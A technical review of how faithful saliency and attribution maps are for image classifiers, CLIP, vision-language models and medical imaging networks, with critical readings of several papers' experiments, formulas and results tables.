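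For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest whenever each copy kept less than about 40% of the pixels. For robust networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful on all four datasets tested. For standard networks without convolutions, the ranking was correct on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on small pictures of clothing.

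This test measures how much a new network can learn about the label from the pixels that remain. It shows which pixels the original network used only if both networks learn the same features, an assumption that Shah and colleagues name as the main limitation. If some pixels are redundant, the new network could reach full accuracy using pixels that the original ignored. The reversed ranking is therefore strong evidence against using a standard network's gradient to find informative pixels, but weaker evidence about which pixels that network uses.

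### Noise in gradient maps

Gradient maps of photographs usually have bright specks scattered across the background. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, describe three earlier explanations:

- The specks are informative, because the network really does use those scattered pixels.
- The gradient of a ReLU network jumps abruptly between nearby images, which produces meaningless local variation. SmoothGrad tries to remove this by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.
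- The output has levelled off, so important pixels have small gradients. This explains why the object can be dark in the map, but not why the background is bright.

Kim and colleagues propose, as a fourth explanation, that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. A ReLU passes on any positive signal, whether or not it helps to identify the object. If background features stay active through every layer, gradients can reach the background pixels. Small gradients in the later layers can then grow as the backward pass multiplies them at each layer.

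To test whether gradients can highlight useless pixels, Kim and colleagues replaced the top-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random values and trained a network on the altered images. Test accuracy barely changed, but the gradient was nonzero inside the patch. They conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful".

That conclusion, like the dispute over suppressors, confuses whether the patch is relevant to the task with whether the network's score responds to it. The patch was irrelevant to the task, but a nonzero gradient means that the score does respond to it. Kim and colleagues gave every image the same patch when they used this set-up to compare attribution methods. Training on a constant patch does little to make the network ignore it, just as with a border that is black in every image. A filter that detects edges on a ship will also respond to edges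 in the patch. Replacing the patch with other values and recording the change in the score would show how much the network depends on it, but Kim and colleagues don't report such a test.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a better idea of how much background features matter. They outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and switched off intermediate-layer activations either on the object or on the background. Switching off object features reduced the correct class's lead more than switching off background features did. Yet the network seemed to pass both kinds of feature forward at similar rates. Kim and colleagues judged this by looking at the activations and left the measurement to others.

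Together, these results suggest that much of the noise reflects real but weak sensitivity. But a pixel can be bright in the map even if removing it from the image wouldn't matter, like the black pixel in the three-pixel network.

Their remedy, RectGrad, changes the backward pass. At each ReLU it multiplies the unit's activation by the signal coming back and blocks the signal if the product is below a threshold. In most of their tests, the threshold blocked all but the top 2% of units in each layer. RectGrad removes most of the background noise and did better than the plain gradient in two tests that retrain the network on altered images:

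| Method | Highest-scoring pixels removed | Lowest-scoring pixels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Plain gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.543 | 0.419 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

Lower is better in both columns. The plain gradient did no better than a random ranking, and RectGrad was most clearly better at finding pixels that a new network can do without. Like Shah and colleagues' test, this one measures how much information pixels carry about the label. The original network still passes background features forward, so a RectGrad map may look clean because it omits weak influences on that network's output.

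## Image and text models: asking for a cat and highlighting the dog

Unlike the classifiers in the previous sections, which choose from a fixed list of labels, CLIP scores how well an image matches any phrase a user types, including the name of something that isn't in the picture. When a user enters "cat" for a photograph of a dog, many attribution methods highlight the dog. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, June 2026) calls this semantic hallucination and traces it to the angles between CLIP's text vectors. The paper's algebra explains why the methods highlight the dog, but it also suggests that the dog's pixels contribute to the "cat" score.

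### From an angle to a heat map

CLIP consists of two networks that work independently. One turns the image $x$ into a vector $v(x)$, and the other turns the text into a vector $t$. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S_t(x) = t \cdot v(x) = \sum_k t_k\, v_k(x)$$

The text enters this score only as a list of weights. The gradient is $\sum_k t_k \nabla v_k$, a weighted sum of the same few hundred maps whatever the user types. It is therefore linear in the text vector: if one text vector is the sum of two others, its gradient map is the sum of their maps. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are linear for the same reason. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) builds the simplest CLIP map by multiplying each patch's features by the text vector, so that map is also linear,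 at least until the software rescales it for display.

Now split the "cat" vector into a part that points along "dog" and a remainder at right angles to it. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two text vectors, then

$$t_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta\; t_{\text{dog}} + t_{\text{rest}}$$

and by linearity the maps split in the same way:

$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta\; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

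The cat map therefore contains the dog map, weighted by the cosine. Bilgiç and colleagues call this term the ghost signal.

Suppose an image has a dog patch, which adds $(1, 0, 0)$ to the image vector, and a grass patch, which adds $(0, 0.1, 1)$. The table shows how much each patch adds to each score before CLIP scales the image vector to length 1.

| Text | Text vector | Dog patch | Grass patch |
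|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| "Cat" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| "Cat" without the "dog" direction | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |

The cosine similarity between "dog" and "cat" is 0.6, and the map for "cat" is brightest on the dog. Software that rescales each map by its own maximum would show the dog at full brightness for both words.

Not every method is linear. AttentionCAM applies a ReLU, CheferCAM also multiplies its maps across layers, and DAAM, a method for image generators, uses a softmax. Bilgiç and colleagues argue that these methods are approximately linear for small changes to the text vector. But removing a direction with a cosine of 0.6 turns the vector by 37 degrees, which isn't obviously small. Their printed Grad-CAM formula differentiates with respect to the text vector, which would give every text the same weights. The usual gradient, taken with respect to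 the feature maps, has the linearity they need up to the final ReLU.

### The formal definition

The paper defines hallucinated attribution for an image that contains class $A$ and not class $B$. Hallucination occurs if the map for the absent class is at least as bright on average:

$$\text{mean}\, V_B(x) \ge \text{mean}\, V_A(x)$$

The dog and cat example doesn't meet this definition. The cat map highlights the dog, but its average is 0.34, compared with 0.5 for the dog map. At a cosine of 0.6, the ghost signal supplies only 60% of the dog map's average, so the remainder would have to supply the other 40% to meet the definition. The derivation therefore explains why the two maps look alike, but doesn't prove that hallucination occurs as the paper defines it.

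The remainder can also cancel the ghost signal. If the dog patch contributed $(1, -0.75, 0)$, it would add 1 to the dog score and $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ to the cat score. The cat map would be blank on the dog, although the formula would still contain 0.6 times the dog map. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP does penalise mismatches between captions and images. An ordinary map of the image cannot show which word a region matched, so the paper's method scores every pair of a word and an image patch. These scores could show whether the dog's pixels match "cat" or another word in the caption.

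### How close the text vectors are

Bilgiç and colleagues measured the cosines between the text vectors of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Across the 499,500 pairs, the minimum was 0.0967, the mean 0.5925 and the maximum 1.0000. (A cosine of 1 probably comes from classes that share a name, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine. Nothing done to the text vector could separate their maps.)

A mean this high is surprising because most pairs of ImageNet classes have little in common. At this mean, the average of the 1,000 vectors has a length of about 0.77, whereas it would be 0.03 if the vectors were at right angles. The class vectors therefore share a large component. This component moves every class's score together, so it cancels when a softmax compares the labels, like the shifted logits earlier, but it remains in the map for a single word.

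*Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes similar behavior in one of the two CLIP maps it combines. That map hardly changes with the query, and for the query "computer" it still gives high values to a chair and a blanket.

If the leak controlled how much a map highlights for an absent class, the cosine should predict that amount. Bilgiç and colleagues found correlations between the two ranging from 0.18 for CheferCAM to 0.35 for Grad-CAM. These are too consistent to be chance, but the cosine accounts for only 3% to 12% of the variation. Their claim that the text vectors alone can predict the severity of hallucination therefore goes too far. The image's contents evidently matter much more.

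### Removing the dog from the word "cat"

The paper's remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), changes the text vector before any attribution method uses it. It has five steps:

1. Collect a dictionary of other concepts that might leak into the map. In the main version, the language model Gemini 3 Flash proposes 40 per class: 15 that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same photographs, and 10 broader or narrower terms.
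2. Discard any concept whose vector is too close to the target's.
3. Find the remaining concept whose vector has the largest dot product, in absolute value, with the current text vector.
4. Subtract from the original text vector its projection onto all the concepts chosen so far. If these form the columns of a matrix $D$, the result is $r = t - D(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top t$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then scale the result to length 1 and compute the map with it.

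In the example, one round turns "cat" into $(0, 0.8, 0)$ and then $(0, 1, 0)$, as in the last row of the table. The dog disappears from the map, and grass becomes the brightest patch. After the same stretching, grass would appear in full colour.

Bilgiç and colleagues say that the ghost signal vanishes by construction. The term does vanish from the formula, but the highlight on the dog may remain. If the dog patch contributed $(1, 0.5, 0)$, the projected map would still give it a score of 0.5. The highlight would disappear completely only if the patch's vector lay entirely in the directions of the removed words, which image vectors need not do.

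The projection also loses information when two concepts are close in meaning. At a cosine of 0.6, the remainder keeps 80% of the original length, but at 0.95 it keeps only 31%. Scaling that smaller remainder back to length 1 more than triples it, along with any accidental effects of wording. Narrower terms carry a similar risk, since removing "poodle" from "dog" could remove much of the evidence in a photograph of a poodle. Synonyms accidentally included in one dictionary lowered the overlap with the correct object by 1.33 points on average.

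Step 2 guards against this loss by leaving the concepts closest to the query in place, but these also leak the most. With ImageNet classes as the dictionary, the cut-offs for the four methods on CLIP were 0.5 or 0.55, below the average cosine of 0.59. If the same text network produced the cut-offs and the average, more than half of the possible distractors stayed in the map, including any dog class with a cosine of 0.6 to a cat class. Bilgiç and colleagues note that cut-offs above 0.9 often suppressed the wrong highlights much more strongly, but they chose the settings that best separated right queries from wrong ones on 20 sample images.

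### What the projection changed

The main experiment used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines. Bilgiç and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, LeGrad, CheferCAM and AttentionCAM to CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. They applied DAAM to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. For each photograph, they generated one map for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen absent class.

In the table, "overlap" compares a map with the outline of the object in the image, so it should be high for the right word and low for the wrong one. "Separation" is the percentage chance that a pixel on the object in the map for the right word outscores any other pixel from either map.

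| Method | Overlap, right word | Overlap, wrong word | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad, CLIP | 58.7 → 61.3 | 40.9 → 40.7 | 79.6 → 80.6 |
| CheferCAM, CLIP | 48.7 → 51.3 | 44.9 → 43.0 | 77.6 → 80.1 |
| AttentionCAM, CLIP | 40.1 → 48.0 | 33.3 → 36.6 | 52.7 → 67.7 |
| Grad-CAM, CLIP | 44.7 → 51.4 | 33.8 → 34.2 | 65.4 → 71.8 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 65.7 → 66.3 | 59.5 → 59.0 | 83.1 → 85.5 |
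| Average of all nine combinations | 48.2 → 51.6 | 40.1 → 40.3 | 70.7 → 75.5 |

Separation improved for every combination, but the average overlap for the wrong word didn't fall, and it rose in four of the nine cases. The projection mostly improved the maps for the right word, which is useful but isn't the suppression of hallucinated objects that the paper claims. The other three dictionaries changed the wrong-word overlap by at most about one point in either direction. On MS COCO, whose photographs often contain several objects, average separation improved by 4.5 to 5.8 points, depending on the dictionary.

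Bilgiç and colleagues also showed heat maps to 200 people and asked which class the model was focusing on, with two objects in the picture and "None of them" as the choices. The projection significantly raised the participants' accuracy, confidence and trust. The dictionary contained the two objects known to be in the picture and one that was absent, which made the task easier than explaining an unfamiliar photograph. The correct answer was the word used to generate the map, so a participant who saw a highlighted dog and answered "dog" was wrong if the word was "cat", even if the dog had produced most of the "cat" score.

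### Is the highlighted dog a hallucination?

In the example, CLIP's "cat" score is 0.48 for the whole image and 0.08 without the dog patch. The dog therefore causally affected the score, so highlighting it is not a hallucination in the sense used so far. A cosine of 0.6 doesn't guarantee this result, because erasing a patch can also change the rest of the image vector. Experiments would have to test whether it happens in a real photograph.

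*Beyond Mean Foils* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) audits a method from *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) that groups an image's patches into regions, hides each region from CLIP and records how far the score falls. The audit used two versions of CLIP on 27,708 labelled photographs from COCO and 1,943 from VOC. For each image, the researchers took the region whose removal lowered the target object's score the most. They kept the cases where at least half of that region lay inside the object's bounding box and the target's score fell by more than the other classes' scores did on average.

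Even among these regions, 63% to 64% on COCO and 40% to 41% on VOC, when hidden, lowered the score of some class not labelled in the image more than the target's score. Hiding what looks like the dog can therefore lower the score for an absent class more than the score for "dog", which is direct evidence that an object's pixels influence the scores of absent objects.

The test is strict because it compares the target with the most affected of up to 79 other classes on COCO and 19 on VOC, and some of the differences are tiny. With all the other classes included, requiring a gap of at least 0.5 logits cut the share of failures from about 64% to 36% on COCO and from about 42% to between 12% and 14% on VOC. Choosing a different region rarely helped, since in more than 92% of the COCO failures none of the eight candidate regions lowered the target's score more than every other class's.

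The projection therefore replaces the question more than it corrects the map. In the example, the score for the projected vector is

$$S_r = \frac{S_{\text{cat}} - 0.6\, S_{\text{dog}}}{0.8}$$

The projected map describes this new score accurately. But if someone searches a photo library for "cat" and CLIP returns a picture of a dog, it does so because of the picture's original "cat" score. The unprojected map correctly highlights the dog, which the projected map leaves out.

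The projected map also doesn't explain a choice between the two labels. That choice depends on $S_{\text{cat}} - S_{\text{dog}}$, and the dog patch contributes $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$ to this difference. The dog therefore counts against "cat", but the projected map gives it zero. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) already presented relative maps of this kind, which show what makes an image more similar to one text than to another.

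Bilgiç and colleagues would probably reply that users want evidence specific to the word they typed. They define a hallucinated explanation by its relation to the text, and someone who asks for "cat" is rarely interested in what cats and dogs share. This is a good defence for some uses, such as when a user asks for one part of a hare and a map of the whole animal wouldn't help. On a dataset with outlines of object parts, the projection raised LeGrad's overlap from 48.3 to 52.1. The defence is weaker when someone is checking why a model made a mistake, since the shared features may be the cause.

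Bilgiç and colleagues can also cite their deletion and insertion tests, which score the image with the original text vector. With projection, the gap between the insertion and deletion scores (higher is better) rose from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM and from 0.59 to 2.60 for AttentionCAM, and stayed the same for LeGrad. So the projected map can also be a better guide to the *original* score, at least when they rank pixels for the classification target. A more revealing test would use the wrong word, by blurring the dog and recording the original "cat" score, but they don't report one.

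### Asking about objects that are not there

*AnswerMap* (2026) runs a test like this on a model that answers questions about images. It cuts an image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip on its own and asks whether the object is in it. It then scores each cell by multiplying the "yes" probabilities of its row and column. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, the model answered "yes" 4,006 times, and 223 of those answers were wrong. The table shows how often a "yes" changed after the experimenters deleted part of the image.

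| Answer | Highlighted region deleted | Random region deleted |
|---|---|---|
| True "yes" | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| False "yes" | 69.5% | 11.2% |

False answers were more fragile in general, but deleting the highlighted region still overturned them about six times as often as deleting a random one. The map of an absent object therefore tends to show what misled the model, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a false answer "is anchored nowhere". The paper does show that maps for false answers have lower peaks. A true "yes" had a higher peak than a false one 83% of the time.

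*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) takes a similar approach to false answers, such as a claim that a cell phone is on a desk. It maps the region responsible for the false answer and tracks the score of the corrected answer while gradually removing that region.

AnswerMap can produce true hallucinated regions for a different reason. If one keyboard is at the top left and another at the bottom right, both rows and both columns get a "yes". Multiplying the row and column scores then gives high values in the other two corners too, even if they are empty. The paper acknowledges this flaw, which is unrelated to the words.

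Attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each patch internally, have almost the opposite problem to a leak. In the same experiments, they barely changed with the query, much as some maps barely changed when the model's weights were randomised.

A strange map under an unusual prompt can also reveal a real weakness in the model. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that CLIP handles negation badly, retrieving images that contain what the query excludes. If a dog raises the score for "a street with no dog", a faithful map has to highlight the dog. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) drew CLIP maps for phrases such as "red object" and "sphere object", found that they located the correct object best for colours, and concluded that CLIP encodes colour better than the other attributes. That conclusion assumes the maps are faithful, because a poor map for "sphere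 object" could come from the model or from the attribution method. Hiding the highlighted object and scoring the phrase again would help to tell which.

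## Medical images: a map on the lesion and a model that looks elsewhere

Hiding part of an image and running the model again shows whether the model used that part. Medical researchers often run an easier check, measuring how much of the saliency map falls inside a radiologist's outline of the lesion. This tests localisation, which some training methods now improve. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) found that, for brain tumour scans, such training moved the maps towards the tumour without clearly making them a better guide to what the network used.

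### Training a network to produce better maps

Explanation regularisation adds a penalty on the saliency map to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The most direct version needs lesion outlines for the training images. GradMask, one of the methods that Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) compared in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trains a two-class network to minimise

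$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\partial\, |\hat y_0 - \hat y_1|}{\partial x} \odot (1 - m) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ are the two outputs, $m$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Any gradient outside the outline raises the loss, so training concentrates the gradient map on the lesion.

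A network can avoid this penalty and still use a clue outside the lesion. Suppose pixel 1 lies on the lesion, pixel 2 is a hospital's corner marker that is either off (0) or on (1), and the difference between the two outputs is

$$x_1 + 4\,\big[\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.25) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.75)\big]$$

Switching the marker on adds 2 to the difference, while the lesion pixel can add at most 1. But the gradient for the marker, pixel 2, is zero both at 0 and at 1, so the penalty is zero and the map shows only the lesion. The marker is locally inert, like pixel 1 of the three-pixel network. The penalty doesn't prevent trained networks from ending up like this, though this example doesn't show how often they do.

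Akter and colleagues studied a method that never uses the outlines, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). For each training image $x_i$, it picks a random change $T_i$, which crops the image and sometimes flips it. If $g$ is the Grad-CAM map, there are now two maps that ought to match: the map of the changed image, $g(T_i(x_i))$, and the original map after the same change, $T_i(g(x_i))$. The penalty for the image is

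$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\ g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\ g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

where "sim" is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant and the sum runs over the 16 images in a training batch. The penalty is small if the map moves with the image and differs from the maps of other images. Nothing in the formula refers to the tumour. A map that reliably followed some other feature of the scan could satisfy it just as well.

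### The brain tumour results

The dataset contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and experienced radiologists outlined the tumours. According to *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026), 708 slices show a meningioma, 1,426 a glioma and 930 a pituitary tumour. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell the three types apart, once with ordinary training and once with CGC. They repeated this on five splits of the data and kept each patient's slices on the same side of every split, so a network couldn't score well by recognising patients.

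They measured localisation with the *pointing game* and *relevance mass accuracy*. The pointing game, which Shu also used on the birds and pets, checks whether the map's brightest pixel falls inside the outline. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the outline. A map with a value of 5 on one tumour pixel and 2 on each of twenty pixels outside the tumour passes the pointing game, but its relevance mass accuracy is 11%.

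They measured faithfulness with the insertion and deletion tests and a variant called IROF, which removes whole patches of neighbouring pixels (70 per image) instead of single pixels.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | higher |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% | higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% | higher |
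| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Both localisation measures improved for all three tumour types, but the faithfulness measures gave mixed results. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness, and that researchers should report the two separately.

The conclusion seems right, but the faithfulness figures are weaker evidence than they look. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them is 0.37 for both networks. The CGC network may simply give the correct class a higher probability when any part of the image is missing, which would raise both curves whatever the maps showed. Deletion and insertion tests work best for comparing several maps of one network, and here the networks differ too. Scores for a random ranking on each network would help separate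 this effect from a change in the maps, but the study doesn't report any. The differences are also smaller than the variation between splits (a standard deviation of about 0.07), and all the training runs used one random seed. The results therefore show no clear gain in faithfulness, but they don't rule one out.

The coarse grid may cause the poor localisation. The images are 384 pixels wide and the last grid has 12 by 12 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a bright cell can easily extend past the edge of a small tumour. The averaging fault that makes Grad-CAM highlight unseen regions is not the cause, because a ResNet-50 averages each feature map before its last layer.

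The results for pituitary tumours are the strangest. With ordinary training, the network classified 94.9% of these slices correctly, but the map's brightest pixel fell on the tumour in only 7.1% of them. Yet the maps' deletion score was 0.07, far better than the 0.39 for gliomas and 0.69 for meningiomas. Perhaps the network used something outside the tumour, and the maps correctly found it. Or perhaps the probability of "pituitary" drops sharply as soon as any part of the image is removed, in which case almost any map would get a good deletion score. The insertion score of only 0.43 favours the second explanation, because the probability must have stayed low until much of the image was restored.

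### Predicting the tumour type without the tumour

In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) report high accuracy on this dataset with no information about the tumour itself, which is independent evidence that a network could do well without using it. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language.) The researchers suspect that the way the dataset was made explains the result. An MRI scan is a three-dimensional volume, but the dataset contains only selected two-dimensional slices, so the selection carries some of the radiologists' knowledge. For example, a pituitary tumour sits at the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy could reveal the tumour's type.

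This shows what a network can learn from the slices, but not what the networks of Akter and colleagues learned, and they are careful not to claim that it does. Still, it makes 94% accuracy poor evidence that a network uses the tumours.

It also makes the improvement in localisation ambiguous. If the ordinary network classified slices by their anatomy, a map that mostly missed the tumour was right. CGC changes the network as well as its maps, so the new maps could also be right if the new network relies more on the tumour. Or the network could still be using the anatomy, even though its maps no longer show this. Testing the network with the tumour blanked out of every slice, and then with everything else blanked out instead, would help to distinguish these possibilities. The radiologists' outlines would make this easy, but the study doesn't include such a test.

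### Do better maps mean better results at another hospital?

A hospital that buys a classifier may care less about the maps than about whether the classifier works on its own patients. Some researchers have treated a map that highlights the right anatomy as a sign that it will. Viviano and colleagues started with this assumption and tested it on data that they had built a shortcut into.

Their artificial images contain one or two crosses, and the network has to classify them by the number of crosses. Every training image also has a small box in a bottom corner, on the left for one class and on the right for the other. In the test images the sides are swapped. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got the test images exactly backwards, with an AUC of 0. (The AUC is the chance that an image from one class gets a higher score than an image from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.)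 Methods that discourage the network from using anything outside the crosses improved the results and moved the maps off the box.

One exception was a network trained on images in which the pixels outside the crosses were shuffled. It could not have learned the box from those images, and it did well on the test images, but its average map still highlighted the box.

The next two tasks used real chest X-rays. The first was to detect an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was the hospital. Most of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two X-ray collections, and most of the sick patients in the test set came from the other. The marked region was a large circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier networks had relied on patients' shoulders. The second task was to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from the front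 or from the back, and the marked regions were boxes around the signs of disease.

The table shows the AUC on the test set and the overlap between the gradient map and the marked region. ActDiff penalises any difference between the network's internal features for the full image and for a copy with the area outside the marked region shuffled.

| Training | AUC, heart | Overlap, heart | AUC, pneumonia | Overlap, pneumonia |
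|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Surroundings shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

On the heart task, the best classifier had the worst maps. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from far below chance to 0.68, while the overlap fell slightly. The overlap also fell for integrated gradients and occlusion. GradMask produced the best maps on this task, but its classifier did no better than chance. Across all their training runs, Viviano and colleagues found a link between overlap and AUC for the crosses but not for the X-rays.

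The maps still contained some evidence of the shortcut. Averaged over 500 test images, the ordinary networks' maps had more weight on the shoulders (and, for pneumonia, the abdomen) when the training data contained the shortcut. A careful reader could have noticed this, at least with a shortcut-free network for comparison, but a hospital with one classifier and one patient's map can't make that comparison.

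The link is so weak partly because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Suppose one hospital's X-rays are brighter, its patients are sicker, and the classifier measures the average brightness of the lungs. The map will lie entirely on the lungs, so it will be well localised, and it will be faithful because the classifier uses those pixels. The classifier will still fail at a hospital with a different machine. Viviano and colleagues likewise suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image, though they caution that they studied small datasets with large, deliberate shifts.

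### What replaces the missing pixels

Neither accuracy nor localisation can show what a network used, so testing a map's faithfulness requires changing the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that the ranking of maps in these tests can depend on how pixels are removed. They used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". Its accuracy on 116 test scans was a modest 57%, but a map can still faithfully describe a mediocre network.

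They removed patches of the scan in four ways. Three fill the patch with a fixed value, which is either far darker than anything in the test scans, far brighter, or equal to the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, stops the rest of the transformer from reading the patch instead of filling it. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) for a random ranking and four of the methods they tested. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine the transformer's attention with gradients of the class score.

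| Ranking | Very dark | Very bright | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With the very dark patches, all five scores lie within 0.012 of each other, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than a random ranking. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps do clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural images. The network has never seen a patch that dark, so its prediction breaks down wherever the patch is. If any dark patch cut the prediction score by 0.5 and losing the lesion cut it by another 0.1, the test would mostly measure how many patches were darkened.

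The top-scoring method changes too. Gradient Attention Rollout is slightly ahead when the deleted patches are made very dark, Grad-CAM is slightly ahead with the other two fixed values, and they tie with attention masking. Gradient Attention Rollout leads when only the first 30% of the deleted patches are counted (0.110 against 0.117), and Grad-CAM leads on the insertion test (0.637 against 0.621). These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. The two methods beat the others fairly consistently, but which of them is better depends on the test.

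Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it avoids odd pixel values. But it only works for transformers, and a network trained on whole scans may still behave unpredictably on a scan with gaps.

### Maps for one class and maps for all of them

A deletion test records the score of a single class, so it can underrate a map that correctly shows everything the network uses. Suppose one patch adds 2 to the malignant score and another adds 2 to the benign score. A map for "malignant" ranks the first patch highest, and deleting that patch lowers the malignant probability. A map of everything the network uses should highlight both patches equally. If the test deletes the benign patch first, the malignant probability *rises* and the map gets a worse score.

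Attention maps are of this general kind because they are the same whichever class the user asks about. With attention masking, the map from the transformer's last layer got a deletion score of 0.407, much worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336 (lower is better). Poolpol and colleagues then built a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't depend on the class by averaging its maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that positive and negative evidence didn't cancel. It scored 0.475, which is worse than the attention map and close to the 0.512 of a random ranking.

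Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from being computed for the class that the test measured. Comparing it with the averaged version isn't perfectly fair to Grad-CAM either, since nobody uses that version in practice and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that it is the best one possible. For a clinician who wants to know why the network classified an image as malignant, the map for that class is the relevant one.

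### Retraining on the damaged images

The retraining tests that favoured RectGrad have one advantage over ordinary deletion tests, because the new network has trained on images with the same holes. Several popular attribution methods did hardly better than random rankings on a benchmark of this kind that Hooker and colleagues introduced.

Retraining gets the network used to the altered images, but as in Shah and colleagues' test, the new network may use clues the original ignored. The brain tumour slices are an extreme example. Suppose the original network relied entirely on the tumour and the map highlighted it perfectly. A network can learn to identify the tumour type from the rest of the slice, so accuracy could stay high after deleting every tumour and retraining, and the test would then rate the map as worthless.

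The holes can also carry information. If a map highlights the left half of every glioma slice and the right half of every meningioma slice, blacking out those halves lets the new network read the tumour type from the position of the black area, whatever the deleted pixels contained. Poolpol and colleagues recount that later work showed fixed replacement values can distort such evaluations, which led to methods like ROAD that use values closer to those of real images. More natural values make the holes harder to detect, which should reduce both the leak and the surprise, but they don't restore the original network.

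### Editing the disease out of an X-ray

The most natural replacement for a lesion is healthy tissue. RadEdit, an image generator for chest X-rays, can repaint a chosen area from a text instruction such as "No pneumonia". Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used it to check what six open models relied on when they answered questions about X-rays. Each question asked whether the image showed evidence of some finding that experts had already marked with a box. A question passed the check if

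- the model correctly answered "yes",
- it switched to "no" after RadEdit removed the finding from the box, and
- it still said "yes" after two separate edits of everything outside the box.

When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, only about 10% of their correct answers passed (1,880 of roughly 18,100). On one dataset, the general-purpose model Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the questions correctly, but only 3.0% of the questions passed. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, answered 57.9% correctly, and 19.9% of the questions passed.

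Shortcuts may not explain all of the other 90%. The finding was always present, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would always be right but would never pass. RadEdit may also leave traces of the disease. A collapsed part of the lung pulls on the structures around it, and repainting the box doesn't move them back. Some findings depend on the whole chest. For example, radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest. Still, a correct answer about a visible lesion was weak evidence that the answer depended on the lesion.

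Xiong and colleagues then compared the maps of 11 attribution methods with the experts' boxes, using only the questions that passed. They drew rectangles around the brightest parts of each map and measured how much these overlapped with the boxes. Averaged over all the direct answers, the overlap was 13% for integrated gradients, 20% for occlusion and 24% for Grad-CAM. Choosing a better brightness cut-off for each model raised the overlap to about 26% for integrated gradients and occlusion.

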